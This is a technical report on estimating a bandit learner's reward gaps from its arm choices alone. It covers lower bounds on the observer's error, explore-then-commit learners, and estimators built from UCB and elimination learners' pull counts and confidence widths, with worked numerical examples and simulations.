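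With more than two arms, low regret still guarantees a large error. No term of the regret sum can exceed the total R, so E[n_i] is at most R/Δ_i, and the lower bound on the error for arm i is still at least (1/16) · min(√(Δ_i/R), 1). But high regret no longer guarantees that an accurate estimate of arm i is possible, because the regret may have come from pulling other arms. This matters more in theory than in practice, since an observer with the record can count each arm's pulls directly.

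Total regret also limits how well an observer can estimate all the arms at once. If every worse arm received at least m expected pulls, regret would be at least m times the sum of the gaps. The least-explored arm therefore has at most R/ΣΔ_i expected pulls, and once that number is at least one, its floor is at least

(1/16) · √(ΣΔ_i / R).

In the three-armed example this is √(0.6/40)/16, or about 0.0077. To bring the higher floor down to that level, a learner would have to pull both worse arms equally often, about 67 times each. UCB instead pulls arm 2 about four times as often as arm 3, because arm 3's gap is twice as large.

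### The least that a good learner can explore

The observer learns about the rewards from the learner's exploration, so a learner that always pulls arm 1 reveals nothing about them. However, its regret grows in proportion to T whenever another arm is better. Only learners that do well on every instance must explore some minimum amount.

Lai and Robbins found that minimum in 1985. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) restates their theorem, the condition is that regret grows more slowly than T^p for every p > 0. A learner that meets this condition on every instance must pull each worse arm i at least about

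log T / KL(arm i ‖ best arm)

times, where KL(arm i ‖ best arm) is the KL divergence of one pull of arm i from one pull of the best arm.

The proof uses a second instance in which arm i is the best. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) raises that arm's mean to μ* + ε and leaves the other arms unchanged. In the running example, arm 2 would rise from 0.4 to slightly above 0.6. Let A be the event that the learner pulls arm 2 in more than half of the rounds. On the original instance A is very unlikely, because it would add at least 100,000 units of regret over a million rounds. On the second instance A is almost certain, because if it does not occur, the learner pulls arm 1 at least T/2 times and has a regret of at least εT/2. The learner's expected regret on this instance is below T^p when T is large, so the probability that A does not occur is at most 2T^(p−1)/ε.

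The inequality of Kaufmann and colleagues, which also supports the floor on the observer's error, now gives

N · KL(arm 2 on the original ‖ arm 2 on the second instance) ≥ d(P(A), P′(A)).

The right-hand side is approximately the logarithm of one over the failure probability. This logarithm is about (1 − p) log T. Letting ε and p shrink towards zero gives the theorem. Guo and colleagues use the inequality in the opposite direction, concluding that two instances are hard to tell apart when the pull count is small.

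For means of 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence of one pull is 0.081, so with T = 1,000,000 the minimum is about 170 pulls of the worse arm, or 34 units of regret. The theorem describes the limit as T goes to infinity, so these figures are only a guide. Garivier and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of pulls for every T, under the mild conditions on the learner mentioned earlier.

The UCB learner in the table made 656 pulls, nearly four times that minimum. Its confidence width, √(2 log T/n), suits Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1. For those rewards the divergence is Δ²/2, so the minimum is 2 log T/Δ², which is also UCB's approximate pull count. A machine that pays one unit with probability 0.4 has a standard deviation of only 0.49, so the learner could have explored less. With only 170 pulls, the floor on the observer's error would have been 0.0048, twice as high. In their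 1985 paper, Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that attains the minimum in the limit, and they introduced the upper confidence bound to do so.

The argument extends to learners with more regret. If regret is at most of order T^p on every instance, for one fixed p below 1, the minimum pull count becomes (1 − p) log T / KL. This covers UCB with a larger α as well as explore-then-commit. If a learner is only guaranteed to be no-regret on every instance, its probability of failing on the second instance still tends to zero, so the pull count must grow without limit. The lower bound on the observer's error therefore tends to zero for every such learner, which means that scarce exploration can make the observer's progress extremely slow but cannot by itself rule out a consistent estimator.

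### Analysts who see the rewards

The same conflict arises in a clinical trial, even though the analyst sees the outcomes. The arms are treatments, and regret is the welfare that participants lose by receiving a worse one. The analyst wants to estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference between two arms' mean outcomes. In a two-armed trial, this is the gap. A bandit algorithm limits the participants' loss by quickly shifting assignments to the better treatment, which leaves few observations of the other.

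Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, study how far one aim limits the other. They prove that for every rule for assigning treatments and every estimator of the effect,

max over instances of (expected error × √regret) ≥ c,

where c is a positive constant. They assume that the gaps have constant size, meaning that they do not shrink as the trial gets longer.

Their proof also compares two instances. Outcomes are −1 or 1, the better arm has mean ξ and the worse arm has mean 0. In the second instance Simchi-Levi and Wang lower the worse arm to −2φ and leave the better arm alone, much like the repair to Guo and colleagues' proof described above. The worse arm receives R/ξ expected pulls, and each contributes at most (16/3)φ² to the KL divergence. Choosing φ = √(3ξ/(32R)) gives an expected error of at least φ/4 on one of the two instances, or about

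0.0765 · √(ξ/R).

This is Guo and colleagues' two-armed bound before they round the constant down to 1/16. The match is exact partly by luck, because outcomes between −1 and 1 double all the distances, while the guessing test that Simchi-Levi and Wang use loses a factor of two. The two bounds have the same form because Guo and colleagues' proof allows the observer to see the rewards as well as the choices. With a gap of constant size, √ξ becomes part of the constant c, leaving the product of error and √regret.

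Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, extend the bound to K arms and drop the assumption about the gaps. They mainly study experiments in which one person's treatment affects the neighbours, but their setting includes ordinary bandits as a special case. For ordinary bandits, they find that the worst-case product of error and √regret is at least of order √K, where the error is the largest over all pairs of arms. The bound for the least-explored arm gives the same rate, since it equals √((K − 1)Δ/R)/16 when all K − 1 worse arms have gap Δ.

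Guo and colleagues' observer cannot control how the learner explores, whereas Simchi-Levi and Wang's analyst designs the learner and can decide in advance how much regret to accept in return for accuracy. Their design first assigns both treatments at random until one is clearly worse. After that, it still assigns the worse one in round t with a probability proportional to t^(−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. (A larger α means less exploration here, the opposite of Guo and colleagues' α.) Over T rounds, these extra assignments add regret of order T^(1−α).

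To estimate the effect, the analyst divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it, so an outcome from a treatment that had a one in a hundred chance of being assigned is multiplied by a hundred. This removes the bias that arises when earlier outcomes influence later assignments, but it increases the variance. The sum of the weighted outcomes has variance of order T^(1+α), so dividing the sum by T gives an error of order T^(−(1−α)/2). The product of this error and the square root of the regret is constant, apart from logarithmic factors. Simchi-Levi and Wang call such a design Pareto optimal, because no other design can improve the rate of either the error or the regret without worsening the rate of the other.

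In their simulations, assigning treatments with equal probability throughout gave the most accurate estimates but regret proportional to T, and UCB had the lowest regret. At α = 1 the theorem guarantees no accuracy, yet the largest error in their two-armed experiment was below 1 per cent. That case was easy because the gap was 1.6 and outcomes were never more than 0.2 from their means. In a second experiment, with means of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, they estimated the difference between the first two arms more accurately than the difference between the last two. The design eliminated the third arm first and so observed it less often, the pattern described above for arms with large gaps.

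The trade-off between regret and accuracy also depends on what the analyst sees after each assignment. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* considers experiments that combine several arms in each round. Richer feedback improves the best attainable combinations of regret and error, mainly by making the estimates more accurate. The observer of a bandit learner is the extreme case, with no feedback about the outcomes.

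Zhang and Wang's own design cycles through the arms for a fixed number of rounds, estimates the rewards from those rounds alone, and then switches to UCB. The fixed schedule helps the analyst, who sees the payouts, but not an observer who sees only the choices. With two arms and a million rounds, a first stage of about 1,400 rounds satisfies their condition. The analyst then has about 700 payouts from arm 2, which give a standard error of about 0.018 in the running example.

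## Exploration that reveals nothing about rewards

The observer can estimate a worse arm's reward accurately only if the learner pulls that arm often, but frequent pulls are not enough. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between arm 1 and arm 2. In the running example with a million rounds, it pulls arm 2 about 500,000 times and incurs 100,000 units of regret. The lower bound on the observer's error falls to 0.00009, and someone who saw the rewards could estimate arm 2's mean with a standard error of 0.0007. But the observer sees only the choices, and every sequence of choices is equally likely whatever the arms' rewards are, so the observer cannot even tell which arm is better.

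This is not a no-regret learner, and one might hope that a learner that eventually favours the best arm has to reveal more.

### Explore-then-commit

Guo and colleagues use explore-then-commit to show that exploration does not always reveal rewards. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) point out in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that companies often work this way. They show two website layouts equally often during a test and then keep the one that seems more profitable. If the company fixes the length of the test in advance, an outsider can see which layout won but not by how much.

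The learner can fix its plan without knowing the gap and still have low regret, as Slivkins (2019) explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. Pulling each arm N times adds regret of order N. Each arm's average reward is then very probably within √(2 log T/N) of its mean, so if the learner commits to the wrong arm, that arm is probably worse by at most twice that amount. The remaining rounds therefore add regret of at most order T·√(log T/N). Increasing N raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two balance when N is about T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3). Total regret is then at most of this order, whatever the gap.

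Guo and colleagues conclude that nobody can usefully estimate the rewards from this learner's choices, because its exploratory pulls reveal nothing about them. Only the arm the learner settles on depends on the rewards. For a given exploration plan there are therefore only K possible records, one for each arm, so an estimator can return at most K different answers. With two arms and the same plan, an observer who sees the learner settle on arm 1 has to give the same estimate for arm 2 whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.5.

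The record therefore contains at most log₂ K bits of information about the means, however long the game lasts. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The limit is one bit for two arms, and about 4.3 bits for the 20 battery protocols in one of Guo and colleagues' experiments. This information is mostly about which arm is best. The observer cannot use pull counts to rank the means of the other arms, as one can with UCB, because the plan determines how often the learner pulls each of them.

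### When more exploration hides the gap

The final choice provides a little information about the gap, because a learner is less likely to settle on the wrong arm when the gap is large. The calculations from here on are new to this report unless a source is named.

Suppose the rewards of both arms follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner pulls each arm n times before committing. The difference between the two averages then follows a bell curve centred on the gap Δ, with a standard deviation of √(2/n). The learner therefore commits to the better arm with probability

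Φ(Δ·√(n/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With 200 pulls of each arm, this probability is Φ(2) = 0.977 for a gap of 0.2 and Φ(3) = 0.999 for a gap of 0.3. The total variation distance between the two distributions of choices is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.02. If someone picked one of the two gaps at random, an observer of the choices could guess it correctly with a probability of only 0.51. If the best mean is the same in both cases, the worse arm's mean differs by 0.1. The total variation distance between the two distributions of that arm's 200 exploratory rewards is then 0.52, so someone who saw those rewards could guess the gap correctly with a probability of 0.76.

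The next table varies the length of the game. The learner explores for T^(2/3) rounds in total, divided equally between the arms.

| Rounds | Exploratory pulls of each arm | Regret if the gap is 0.2 | Total variation distance, choices | Total variation distance, worse arm's exploratory rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 25 | 0.097 | 0.22 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 75 | 0.021 | 0.52 |
| 64,000 | 800 | 160 | 0.00003 | 0.84 |

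The observer can best tell these two gaps apart when the learner pulls each arm about 32 times. The learner's mistakes are the only evidence about the size of the gap, and with longer exploration it almost always settles on the better arm in both cases. Regret rises more than sixfold from the first row to the last while the gap becomes harder to infer, the opposite of what happens with elimination and UCB.

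The effect on the observer's error is just as large. Suppose the observer knows that the best mean is 1 and that the other lies between 0 and 0.8, so the gap is between 0.2 and 1. We can apply the two-instance argument to these two extremes, using the distribution of the choices alone:

larger expected error ≥ (0.8/2) · (1 − TV(choices)).

With 200 pulls of each arm, the distance is 0.023 and the error floor is 0.39. With 800 pulls, the floor rises to 0.40. An observer who ignored the record and always guessed a gap of 0.6 would have an error of exactly 0.4 on both instances. The general lower bound, which depends only on the pull count, is 0.013 for the 8,000-round game and 0.009 for the 64,000-round game. It is correct in both games but far below the error the observer cannot avoid.

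### How much of the evidence reaches the choices

The general bound is so low here because its proof lets the observer see the rewards. A sharper bound uses the divergence between the choices alone. The probability of a full record is the probability of its choices multiplied by the probability of its rewards given those choices. Dividing the probability on M by the probability on M′, taking logarithms and averaging over records from M gives

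KL(full record) = KL(choices) + E[KL(rewards given the choices)].

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, states this identity for any summary of a bandit's history. Here the summary is the sequence of choices. The last term measures the evidence that the rewards would add for someone who already had the choices. It is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative, and therefore

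KL(choices) ≤ KL(full record) = N · KL(one pull).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that no summary of the data can contain more evidence than the data themselves. Pinsker's inequality then gives the sharper bound:

larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − √(KL(choices)/2)).

In the 8,000-round game with a gap of 0.2, the learner pulls the worse arm 373 times on average, including the many pulls that follow an occasional wrong commitment. When the alternative is a gap of 0.3, each of these pulls adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 1.86 in the full record. The choices account for 0.043 of this, or about 2 per cent. In the 64,000-round game, the full divergence rises to 4.0, but the part in the choices falls to 0.0003.

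One can also divide the divergence of the choices by round:

KL(choices) = Σ_t E[KL(choice in round t, given the earlier choices)].

For the coin-tossing learner, every term is zero. For explore-then-commit, only the first choice after exploration contributes, because the exploratory choices follow the plan and all later choices repeat the same arm. An observer keeps learning only while the probabilities of the next choice, given the earlier choices, differ between the two instances.

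A learner's choices can also reveal almost all of its rewards. Suppose each reward is either one or zero, and the learner stays on an arm after a one and switches after a zero. Each choice then reveals the previous reward, so the observer misses only the reward from the last round. In the running example, this learner pulls arm 2 in about 40 per cent of rounds, less often than the coin-tossing learner does. Yet the observer can estimate arm 2's mean practically as well as someone who sees the rewards, by counting how often the learner stays on that arm after pulling it. The two learners explore by similar amounts and both have regret that grows in proportion to T, but only this learner's choices reveal its rewards.

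Balsubramani shows that for common reward distributions, including Bernoulli and Gaussian with known variance, each arm's pull count and total reward contain all the evidence in the full record, making the order of the pulls unnecessary. The observer does not have the reward totals, so the order and timing of the pulls may contain evidence that the counts do not.

### What has to depend on the gap

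Guo and colleagues conclude that the learner's behaviour must depend on the instance, for example by producing different sequences of choices when the gaps change. The two-instance argument shows that, for any two different fixed gaps, the observer's error can tend to zero on both instances only if the total variation distance between the distributions of the learner's choices tends to 1. Under explore-then-commit with a fixed plan, this distance tends to zero.

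Even very low regret does not guarantee such a difference. Take a learner that pulls each arm (log T)² times and then commits. With the Gaussian rewards used above, its regret is at most about

Δ·(log T)² + Δ·T·exp(−Δ²(log T)²/4).

For any fixed gap, the second term tends to zero, so regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This learner therefore meets the condition in Lai and Robbins's theorem, although its exploration reveals nothing about the gap. The example matters mainly in theory, because with a gap of 0.2 the second term becomes negligible only after about 10^43 rounds.

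In practice, a designer who wants low regret for every gap at a given game length has to let exploration depend on the rewards. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) notes that a learner with a fixed exploration schedule cannot do better than regret of about T^(2/3) across all gaps. One such learner is epsilon-greedy, which explores at random in round t with a probability such as t^(−1/3) and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. Over a million rounds, it makes about 7,500 exploratory pulls of arm 2, whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.4. Its other pulls may switch between the arms early on, while the averages are close, and this gives the observer some evidence about the rewards. Once the better arm is clearly ahead, the remaining pulls of arm 2 follow the schedule and add almost no evidence.

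Explore-then-commit reveals much more about the rewards if the learner uses them to decide when to stop exploring. In one version studied by Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, the learner alternates between two arms until their averages differ by more than √(4 log(T/(2n))/n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of pulls of each arm so far. If the averages equalled the true means in a million-round game, exploration would end after about 660 pulls of each arm for a gap of 0.2 and about 330 for a gap of 0.3. Real stopping times vary around these values, but the number of exploratory pulls still gives an observer evidence about the gap. Pull counts under elimination and UCB also provide such evidence.

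A fixed plan can also reveal the gap if the learner knew the gap when making the plan. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore give the best number of exploratory pulls for such a learner. Over a million rounds, that number is 698 per arm for a gap of 0.2 and 344 for a gap of 0.3. An observer who knew the formula could recover a gap near 0.2 to within about 0.0002 by counting those pulls. A bandit learner normally can learn about the gap only from the rewards, so its exploration can reveal the gap only if the timing or frequency of that exploration responds to them. The observer also has to know something about that response, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accurate reward estimates for every no-regret learner.

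### Repeated runs of the same learner

An observer who cannot learn the gap Δ from one record of an explore-then-commit learner's choices can estimate it from many records if the learner starts afresh on the same arms each time. The share of runs that end on the better arm estimates Φ(Δ·√(n/2)), and inverting this function gives an estimate of Δ.

With 200 pulls of each arm and a gap of 0.2, the learner settles on the wrong arm about once in 44 runs. The observer's estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 0.28/√m after m runs, so reaching 0.02 takes about 190 runs. Someone who knew the best mean and saw the worse arm's rewards would need 13 runs. With 800 pulls of each arm, the learner settles on the wrong arm about once in 32,000 runs, so the observer would need tens of thousands of runs to see even a few mistakes.

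Guo and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning from improving demonstrators also need many demonstrations, because they estimate averages over a population of runs. More runs of the coin-tossing learner would still reveal nothing about the rewards, since its choices have the same distribution whatever the rewards are.

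## Estimators for elimination and upper-confidence-bound learners

The number of times an elimination or UCB learner pulls a worse arm depends on the gap, so the simplest way to estimate the gap is to work backwards from that number.

### Estimating gaps from pull counts

Standard results say that an efficient learner pulls a worse arm i about log T/Δ_i² times, multiplied by some constant. Solving for the gap gives the estimator

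Δ̂_i = C₀ · √(log T / n_i),

where n_i is the final pull count and C₀ is the same for every arm. An observer could use it without knowing the learner's algorithm. But Guo and colleagues point out that it is not consistent, which means that its error does not tend to zero as the game gets longer.

Suppose the learner pulls arm i exactly c·log T/Δ_i² times. The estimator then returns C₀/√c times the true gap. If that ratio is 0.7, the estimate is 30 per cent too low however large T is. The right value of C₀ is √c, which depends on the algorithm. At α = 0, c is about 2 for UCB and 8 for elimination. For larger α, the pull count grows like T^α instead of log T, so with any fixed C₀ the estimate shrinks towards zero as T grows.

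The table applies three constants to the two-armed example, with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds. The pull counts again assume that each arm's average equals its true mean. The last column uses the learner's own confidence width, as described below.

| Learner | Pulls of arm 2 | C₀ = 1 | C₀ = √2 | C₀ = 2√2 | Using the learner's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, α = 0 | 656 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.410 | 0.200 |
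| Elimination, α = 0 | 2,763 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| UCB, α = 0.25 | 5,266 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.200 |

### When final counts are enough

Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to using an estimator that doesn't account for how the algorithm behaves from round to round. Later work on pull counts suggests that, for UCB, the estimator lacks only the right constant. In *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2022) prove that the regret of a two-armed UCB learner, divided by log T, tends to 2/Δ. The pull count of the worse arm divided by log T therefore tends to 2/Δ², so an observer who knows that C₀ should be √2 has a consistent estimator. They prove the same limit for Thompson sampling when the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and the learner's rule is designed for such rewards.

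With C₀ = √2 the table still shows 0.205 instead of 0.200, because the formula leaves out the confidence width of the best arm. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, include it. They show that, for a UCB learner with width √(2 log T/n), the ratio of each arm's pull count to a certain non-random number tends to 1. That number depends only on T and the gaps. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, had earlier described how UCB divides its pulls as a function of the gap. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, allow other widths and bound the error for games of finite length. Rearranged, their equation for the limiting counts is

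width of arm i − width of the best arm = Δ_i.

This balance of scores gave 656 pulls in the running example, and these theorems show that in long games the actual pull counts differ from the predicted ones by only a small percentage. An observer who knows the width formula can put the final counts into the equation and solve for the gap. If arm 2's count is 1 per cent away from its predicted value, the estimated gap is off by about half a per cent. None of these papers is about an observer who can't see the rewards, but their results imply that the final counts are enough to estimate the gap for a UCB learner whose constants the observer knows exactly.

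The proven convergence is slow. Khamaru and Zhang's argument holds on an event with a guaranteed probability of 1 − 6/log T, which is only 57 per cent at a million rounds. The main term in Han and colleagues' bound on the relative error of the counts is about 0.55 for the same game, before multiplication by an unspecified constant. In Han and colleagues' simulations, however, the average pull counts over 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds with two arms closely followed the formula for gaps between 0.01 and 0.05.

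Some other learners' counts do not settle down in this way. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) examines this instability in variants of UCB that aim for the lowest worst-case regret. *Thompson sampling* (2026) shows that, under Thompson sampling, the counts of worse arms and of a single best arm converge to predictable values, but the counts of arms tied for best do not.

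### Elimination: the width at the last pull

For an elimination learner, the switching round of an arm is the round of its last pull. Guo and colleagues' Procedure 1 takes the most-pulled arm to be the best and estimates the gap of every other arm i as

Δ̂_i = 2C_i,

where C_i is the arm's confidence width at its switching round. The estimated mean is then μ* − 2C_i.

The estimator works because the learner's decision to remove the arm approximately determines its belief gap, the difference between its current estimates of the two arms' rewards. The learner drops the arm after the last pull because the belief gap is then at least two widths. It kept the arm one epoch earlier, so the gap was then less than two widths. Neither the gap nor this threshold can change much in one epoch. In the running example, arm 2 has about 2,763 pulls, so one more payout moves each average by at most 0.0004,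 and the threshold shrinks by less than 0.0001. The value 2C_i is therefore within 0.001 of the learner's belief gap.

The learner never pulls an arm again after removing it, so the arm's final pull count equals its count at the switching round. At α = 0, Procedure 1 is therefore the simple estimator with C₀ = 2√2. To find this constant, the observer needs to know the elimination rule but not the order of the pulls.

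With more than two arms, the learner compares each average with the highest one, which may belong to a nearly optimal arm rather than the best. This matters little, because all the remaining arms have been pulled equally often. If each has been pulled many times, their averages are all close to their means, and the highest average is close to μ*.

### UCB: the round where the scores cross

A UCB learner never removes an arm for good. Guo and colleagues therefore define its switching round for arm i as the last pull of arm i that comes before a pull of the most-pulled arm. Their Procedure 2 estimates the gap as

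Δ̂_i = C_i − C_best,

with both confidence widths taken at that round.

When the learner pulls arm i, that arm's score is at least as high as the best arm's:

average of arm i + C_i ≥ average of the best arm + C_best.

The belief gap is then at most C_i − C_best. When the learner next pulls the best arm, the inequality reverses, so the belief gap is at least the difference between the widths at that moment. In between, the learner has pulled arm i exactly once and the best arm not at all, so the two bounds nearly coincide and the difference between the widths is close to the belief gap. The estimate uses the sum of two equal widths for elimination, because elimination waits until the confidence intervals separate, and the difference for UCB, because UCB compares only the upper ends of the intervals.

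In the running example with α = 0, T = 1,000,000 and 656 pulls of arm 2, the observer calculates

C_2 = √(2 × 13.8155/656) = 0.2052 and C_1 = √(2 × 13.8155/999,344) = 0.0053.

The difference is 0.200, so the estimated mean of arm 2 is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. These figures use the final counts instead of the counts at the switching round. This hardly affects the estimate, because near the end of this game the learner pulls arm 2 about once in 60,000 rounds, and C_1 changes by only 0.0002 in that time.

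### Recovering the learner's average, including its error

Now suppose that arm 2's payouts happen to average 0.38 instead of 0.40, while arm 1's average is still 0.60. The learner's estimated gap is then 0.22, and the scores balance when C_2 is 0.2253, which happens at about 545 pulls. The observer sees these pulls, calculates C_2 − C_1 = 0.220, and estimates arm 2's mean as 0.38.

The observer has recovered the learner's average reward almost exactly without seeing any payouts, but that average is 0.02 below the arm's true mean. An error of this size is normal, because the average of 545 payouts from this arm has a standard error of 0.021. The observer cannot correct the error, because a learner facing a true gap of 0.22 and receiving typical rewards would make about the same number of pulls.

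*A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (Chen and Lu, 2025) describes this link between counts and averages for two-armed UCB. When the gap is large compared with the final confidence widths, the correlation between the worse arm's pull count and its average reward tends to 1 as the game gets longer. The count's correlation with the better arm's average tends to 0, because the learner has pulled that arm so often that its average barely varies. When the gap is very small, the learner pulls both arms about equally often. Each arm's count then has a correlation of about 0.71 with its own average and −0.71 with the other arm's, so it reflects the difference between the two averages. In the running example, the standard error of 0.019 in arm 2's average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 120 in its pull count.

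Most of the observer's error is therefore the learner's own error. For 656 pulls, Guo and colleagues' inequalities put C_2 − C_1 within about 0.002 of the belief gap, which is less than a tenth of the belief gap's random error. An observer who had the reward record and knew μ* could do hardly any better by averaging arm 2's payouts. In explore-then-commit with a fixed plan, by contrast, nearly all the evidence is in the rewards rather than the choices. With elimination, the observer who sees only choices does slightly worse relative to the one who has the rewards and μ*. Each arm has 2,763 pulls when the learner removes arm 2, so the errors in both averages matter, and the belief gap has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.009 for arm 2's average alone.

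The observer can also say how uncertain the estimate is. Khamaru and Zhang prove that when an arm's pull count settles near a fixed number, its average reward approximately follows a bell curve around the true mean, as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. If the observer knows that the arm pays either one unit or nothing, an estimated mean of 0.38 implies a standard deviation of 0.485 per payout. With 545 pulls, the usual 95 per cent interval is 0.38 ± 0.041, which includes the true mean of 0.4. For other kinds of reward, the observer would need to learn the variance from another source, since they cannot read it directly from the choices.

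### How close the estimators come to the lower bound

Guo and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers both procedures. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there is a single best arm, and that the game is long enough for the learner to identify it. If arm i is not the best, then

E|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≤ C · √( log(E[n_i]·√K) / E[n_i] ),

where K is the number of arms and C is a constant that does not depend on the bandit, the learner's α or the number of rounds. The theorem adds that E[n_i] is at least a constant times (T^α − 1)/(αΔ_i²). The pull count therefore grows without limit, even at α = 0, and the error tends to zero.

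Apart from the logarithm, this upper bound shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound on the observer's error, in proportion to one over the square root of the pull count. Guo and colleagues call their estimators optimal in this sense. The gap between the bounds is still wide in practice. With two arms and 656 pulls, the lower bound is 0.0024, while the upper bound would be 0.10 even if C were 1. The expected error of the average payout, about 0.015, is between them.

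The logarithm probably comes from the method of proof. In the limit theorems for UCB, the typical error of an arm's average shrinks like 1/√n_i, without a logarithmic factor. But those theorems describe typical games, whereas Theorem 2 bounds an expectation that also includes rare games in which the learner settles on the wrong arm.

### Why the proof is difficult

Once C_i − C_best is close to the belief gap, it remains to show that the learner's averages are close to the true means at the switching round. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a fixed number of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean. It does not apply directly here because the number of payouts depends on the payouts themselves.

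This dependence makes the averages too low on the whole. If arm 2's early rewards are low, the learner pulls it less, and the average stays low because few new rewards arrive to correct it. If its early rewards are high, the learner pulls it more, and the average falls back towards the true mean. Chen and Lu estimate the bias from the correlation between an arm's count and its average. For the running example, the same reasoning gives a bias of about −0.004 in arm 2's average, so the observer's estimate of the gap is about 0.004 too high. This is small compared with the standard error of 0.019, but a proof still has to account for it.

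The switching round cannot be identified when it happens, because whether the learner is pulling arm 2 for the last time depends on later rewards. Results about sampling that stops based on past data therefore do not apply to this round. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each arm's rewards as a list fixed before the game begins, with each pull reading the next entry. They require the average of the first n entries to be accurate for every n the learner might reach, so it no longer matters where the learner stops.

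The logarithm in Theorem 2 comes from this step. Write κ for 4(T^α − 1)/(αΔ_i²), which is about 1,382 in the running example. The learner very probably pulls arm 2 at most 8κ times. For each n up to 8κ, Guo and colleagues allow the average to differ from the mean by up to √(log(8κ)/n). Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a larger error at any one n to 1/(32κ²), so the probability of a larger error at one or more of these n is at most 8κ/(32κ²) = 1/(4κ). In the example, this probability is less than 0.0002, but the allowed error is 3.05/√n, about six times the standard error.

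They also need a minimum for each arm's pull count, since an average over a few payouts would be useless. Under elimination, all remaining arms have equal counts, so one minimum covers them. Under UCB, the counts differ, and the proof treats each arm separately.

The learner must pull the best arm at least once between rounds T/2 and 3T/4, because the worse arms do not get enough pulls to fill that interval. When it does, the best arm has a higher score than the worse arm i. If arm i had fewer than κ/32 pulls by then, its confidence width would be large enough to give it the higher score, so it must have at least κ/32 pulls.

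By a similar contradiction, the best arm must already have at least κ/968 pulls when arm i is about to be pulled for the (κ/32)th time. If it had fewer, its confidence width would be so large that the learner would pull it instead of arm i. Guo and colleagues believe that this is the first lower bound of its kind on how often UCB has pulled the best arm by the switching round.

These minimum counts are very conservative. In the running example, they guarantee 43 pulls of arm 2 and two of arm 1, but the learner pulls arm 2 about 656 times and arm 1 more than 900,000 times. Theorem 2 is therefore useful for understanding how the error shrinks, but its constant is a poor guide to the size of the error in a particular game.

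### Simulated bandits

Guo and colleagues' main simulations have two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and means of 1 and 0.5. They ran UCB learners with α = 0.15 and α = 0.25 in games of 500 to 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. A parallel set with elimination learners used 250 runs and gave similar results.

Learners with α = 0.25 had more regret than those with α = 0.15, and the observer estimated their rewards more accurately. For games of 5,000 rounds with a true gap of 0.5, the balance of scores predicts about 101 pulls of the worse arm at α = 0.15 and 159 at α = 0.25. The corresponding standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.08.

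When Guo and colleagues plotted the mean squared error against regret instead of the number of rounds, the curves for the two values of α overlapped. On logarithmic axes, the fitted lines had slopes very close to −1, so doubling the regret halved the squared error. This agrees with the trade-off between regret and error described earlier. It also supports the view that the observer's error is essentially the learner's error, since the squared error of the worse arm's average is about 1/n and the regret is 0.5n.

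These simulations do not meet the conditions of Theorem 2. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, and Gaussian rewards can fall outside that range. With two arms, it also requires at least 64(T^α − 1)/(αΔ²) rounds, and the proof uses twice that figure. With α = 0.25, even games of 5,000 rounds are too short, and with α = 0.15, only games longer than about 4,300 rounds qualify. The estimators evidently work under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

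A second experiment used four arms with mean rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and a reward variance of 1/4. The observer's error was largest for the arm with the largest gap, which the learner pulls least.

In another test, the gap shrank as the game got longer, following Δ = T^(−β), with β equal to 0.05 or 0.5. The absolute error fell with T in both cases, and faster for β = 0.5. But when β = 0.5 and rewards have variance 1, the learner splits its pulls almost equally, and the difference between its two averages has a standard deviation of about 2/√T, twice the gap of 1/√T. The observer's estimate therefore remains too noisy to show which arm is better, even as its absolute error shrinks.

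Guo and colleagues also tested the simple estimator C₀√(log T/n_i) with C₀ equal to 0.2, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5. They used the two-armed bandit with means of 1 and 0.5, games of 500 to 1,000 rounds and 50 runs. If the learner used α = 0.15, as in the main experiment, the correct constant would rise from about 1.28 at 500 rounds to 1.42 at 1,000. A value of 1.5 would therefore be close at 1,000 rounds, but only by coincidence, and the correct constant would move away from it in longer games.

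### Battery and gene data

The battery experiments use data from Attia and colleagues on 224 battery-charging protocols. Each protocol is an arm, and its reward is the battery's lifetime. Guo and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each protocol's lifetimes, which came partly from real tests and partly from a physical simulation. They then ran a UCB learner with α = 0.25 on the fitted distributions. They scaled the learner's confidence width to the spread of the lifetimes, and the observer used the same width.

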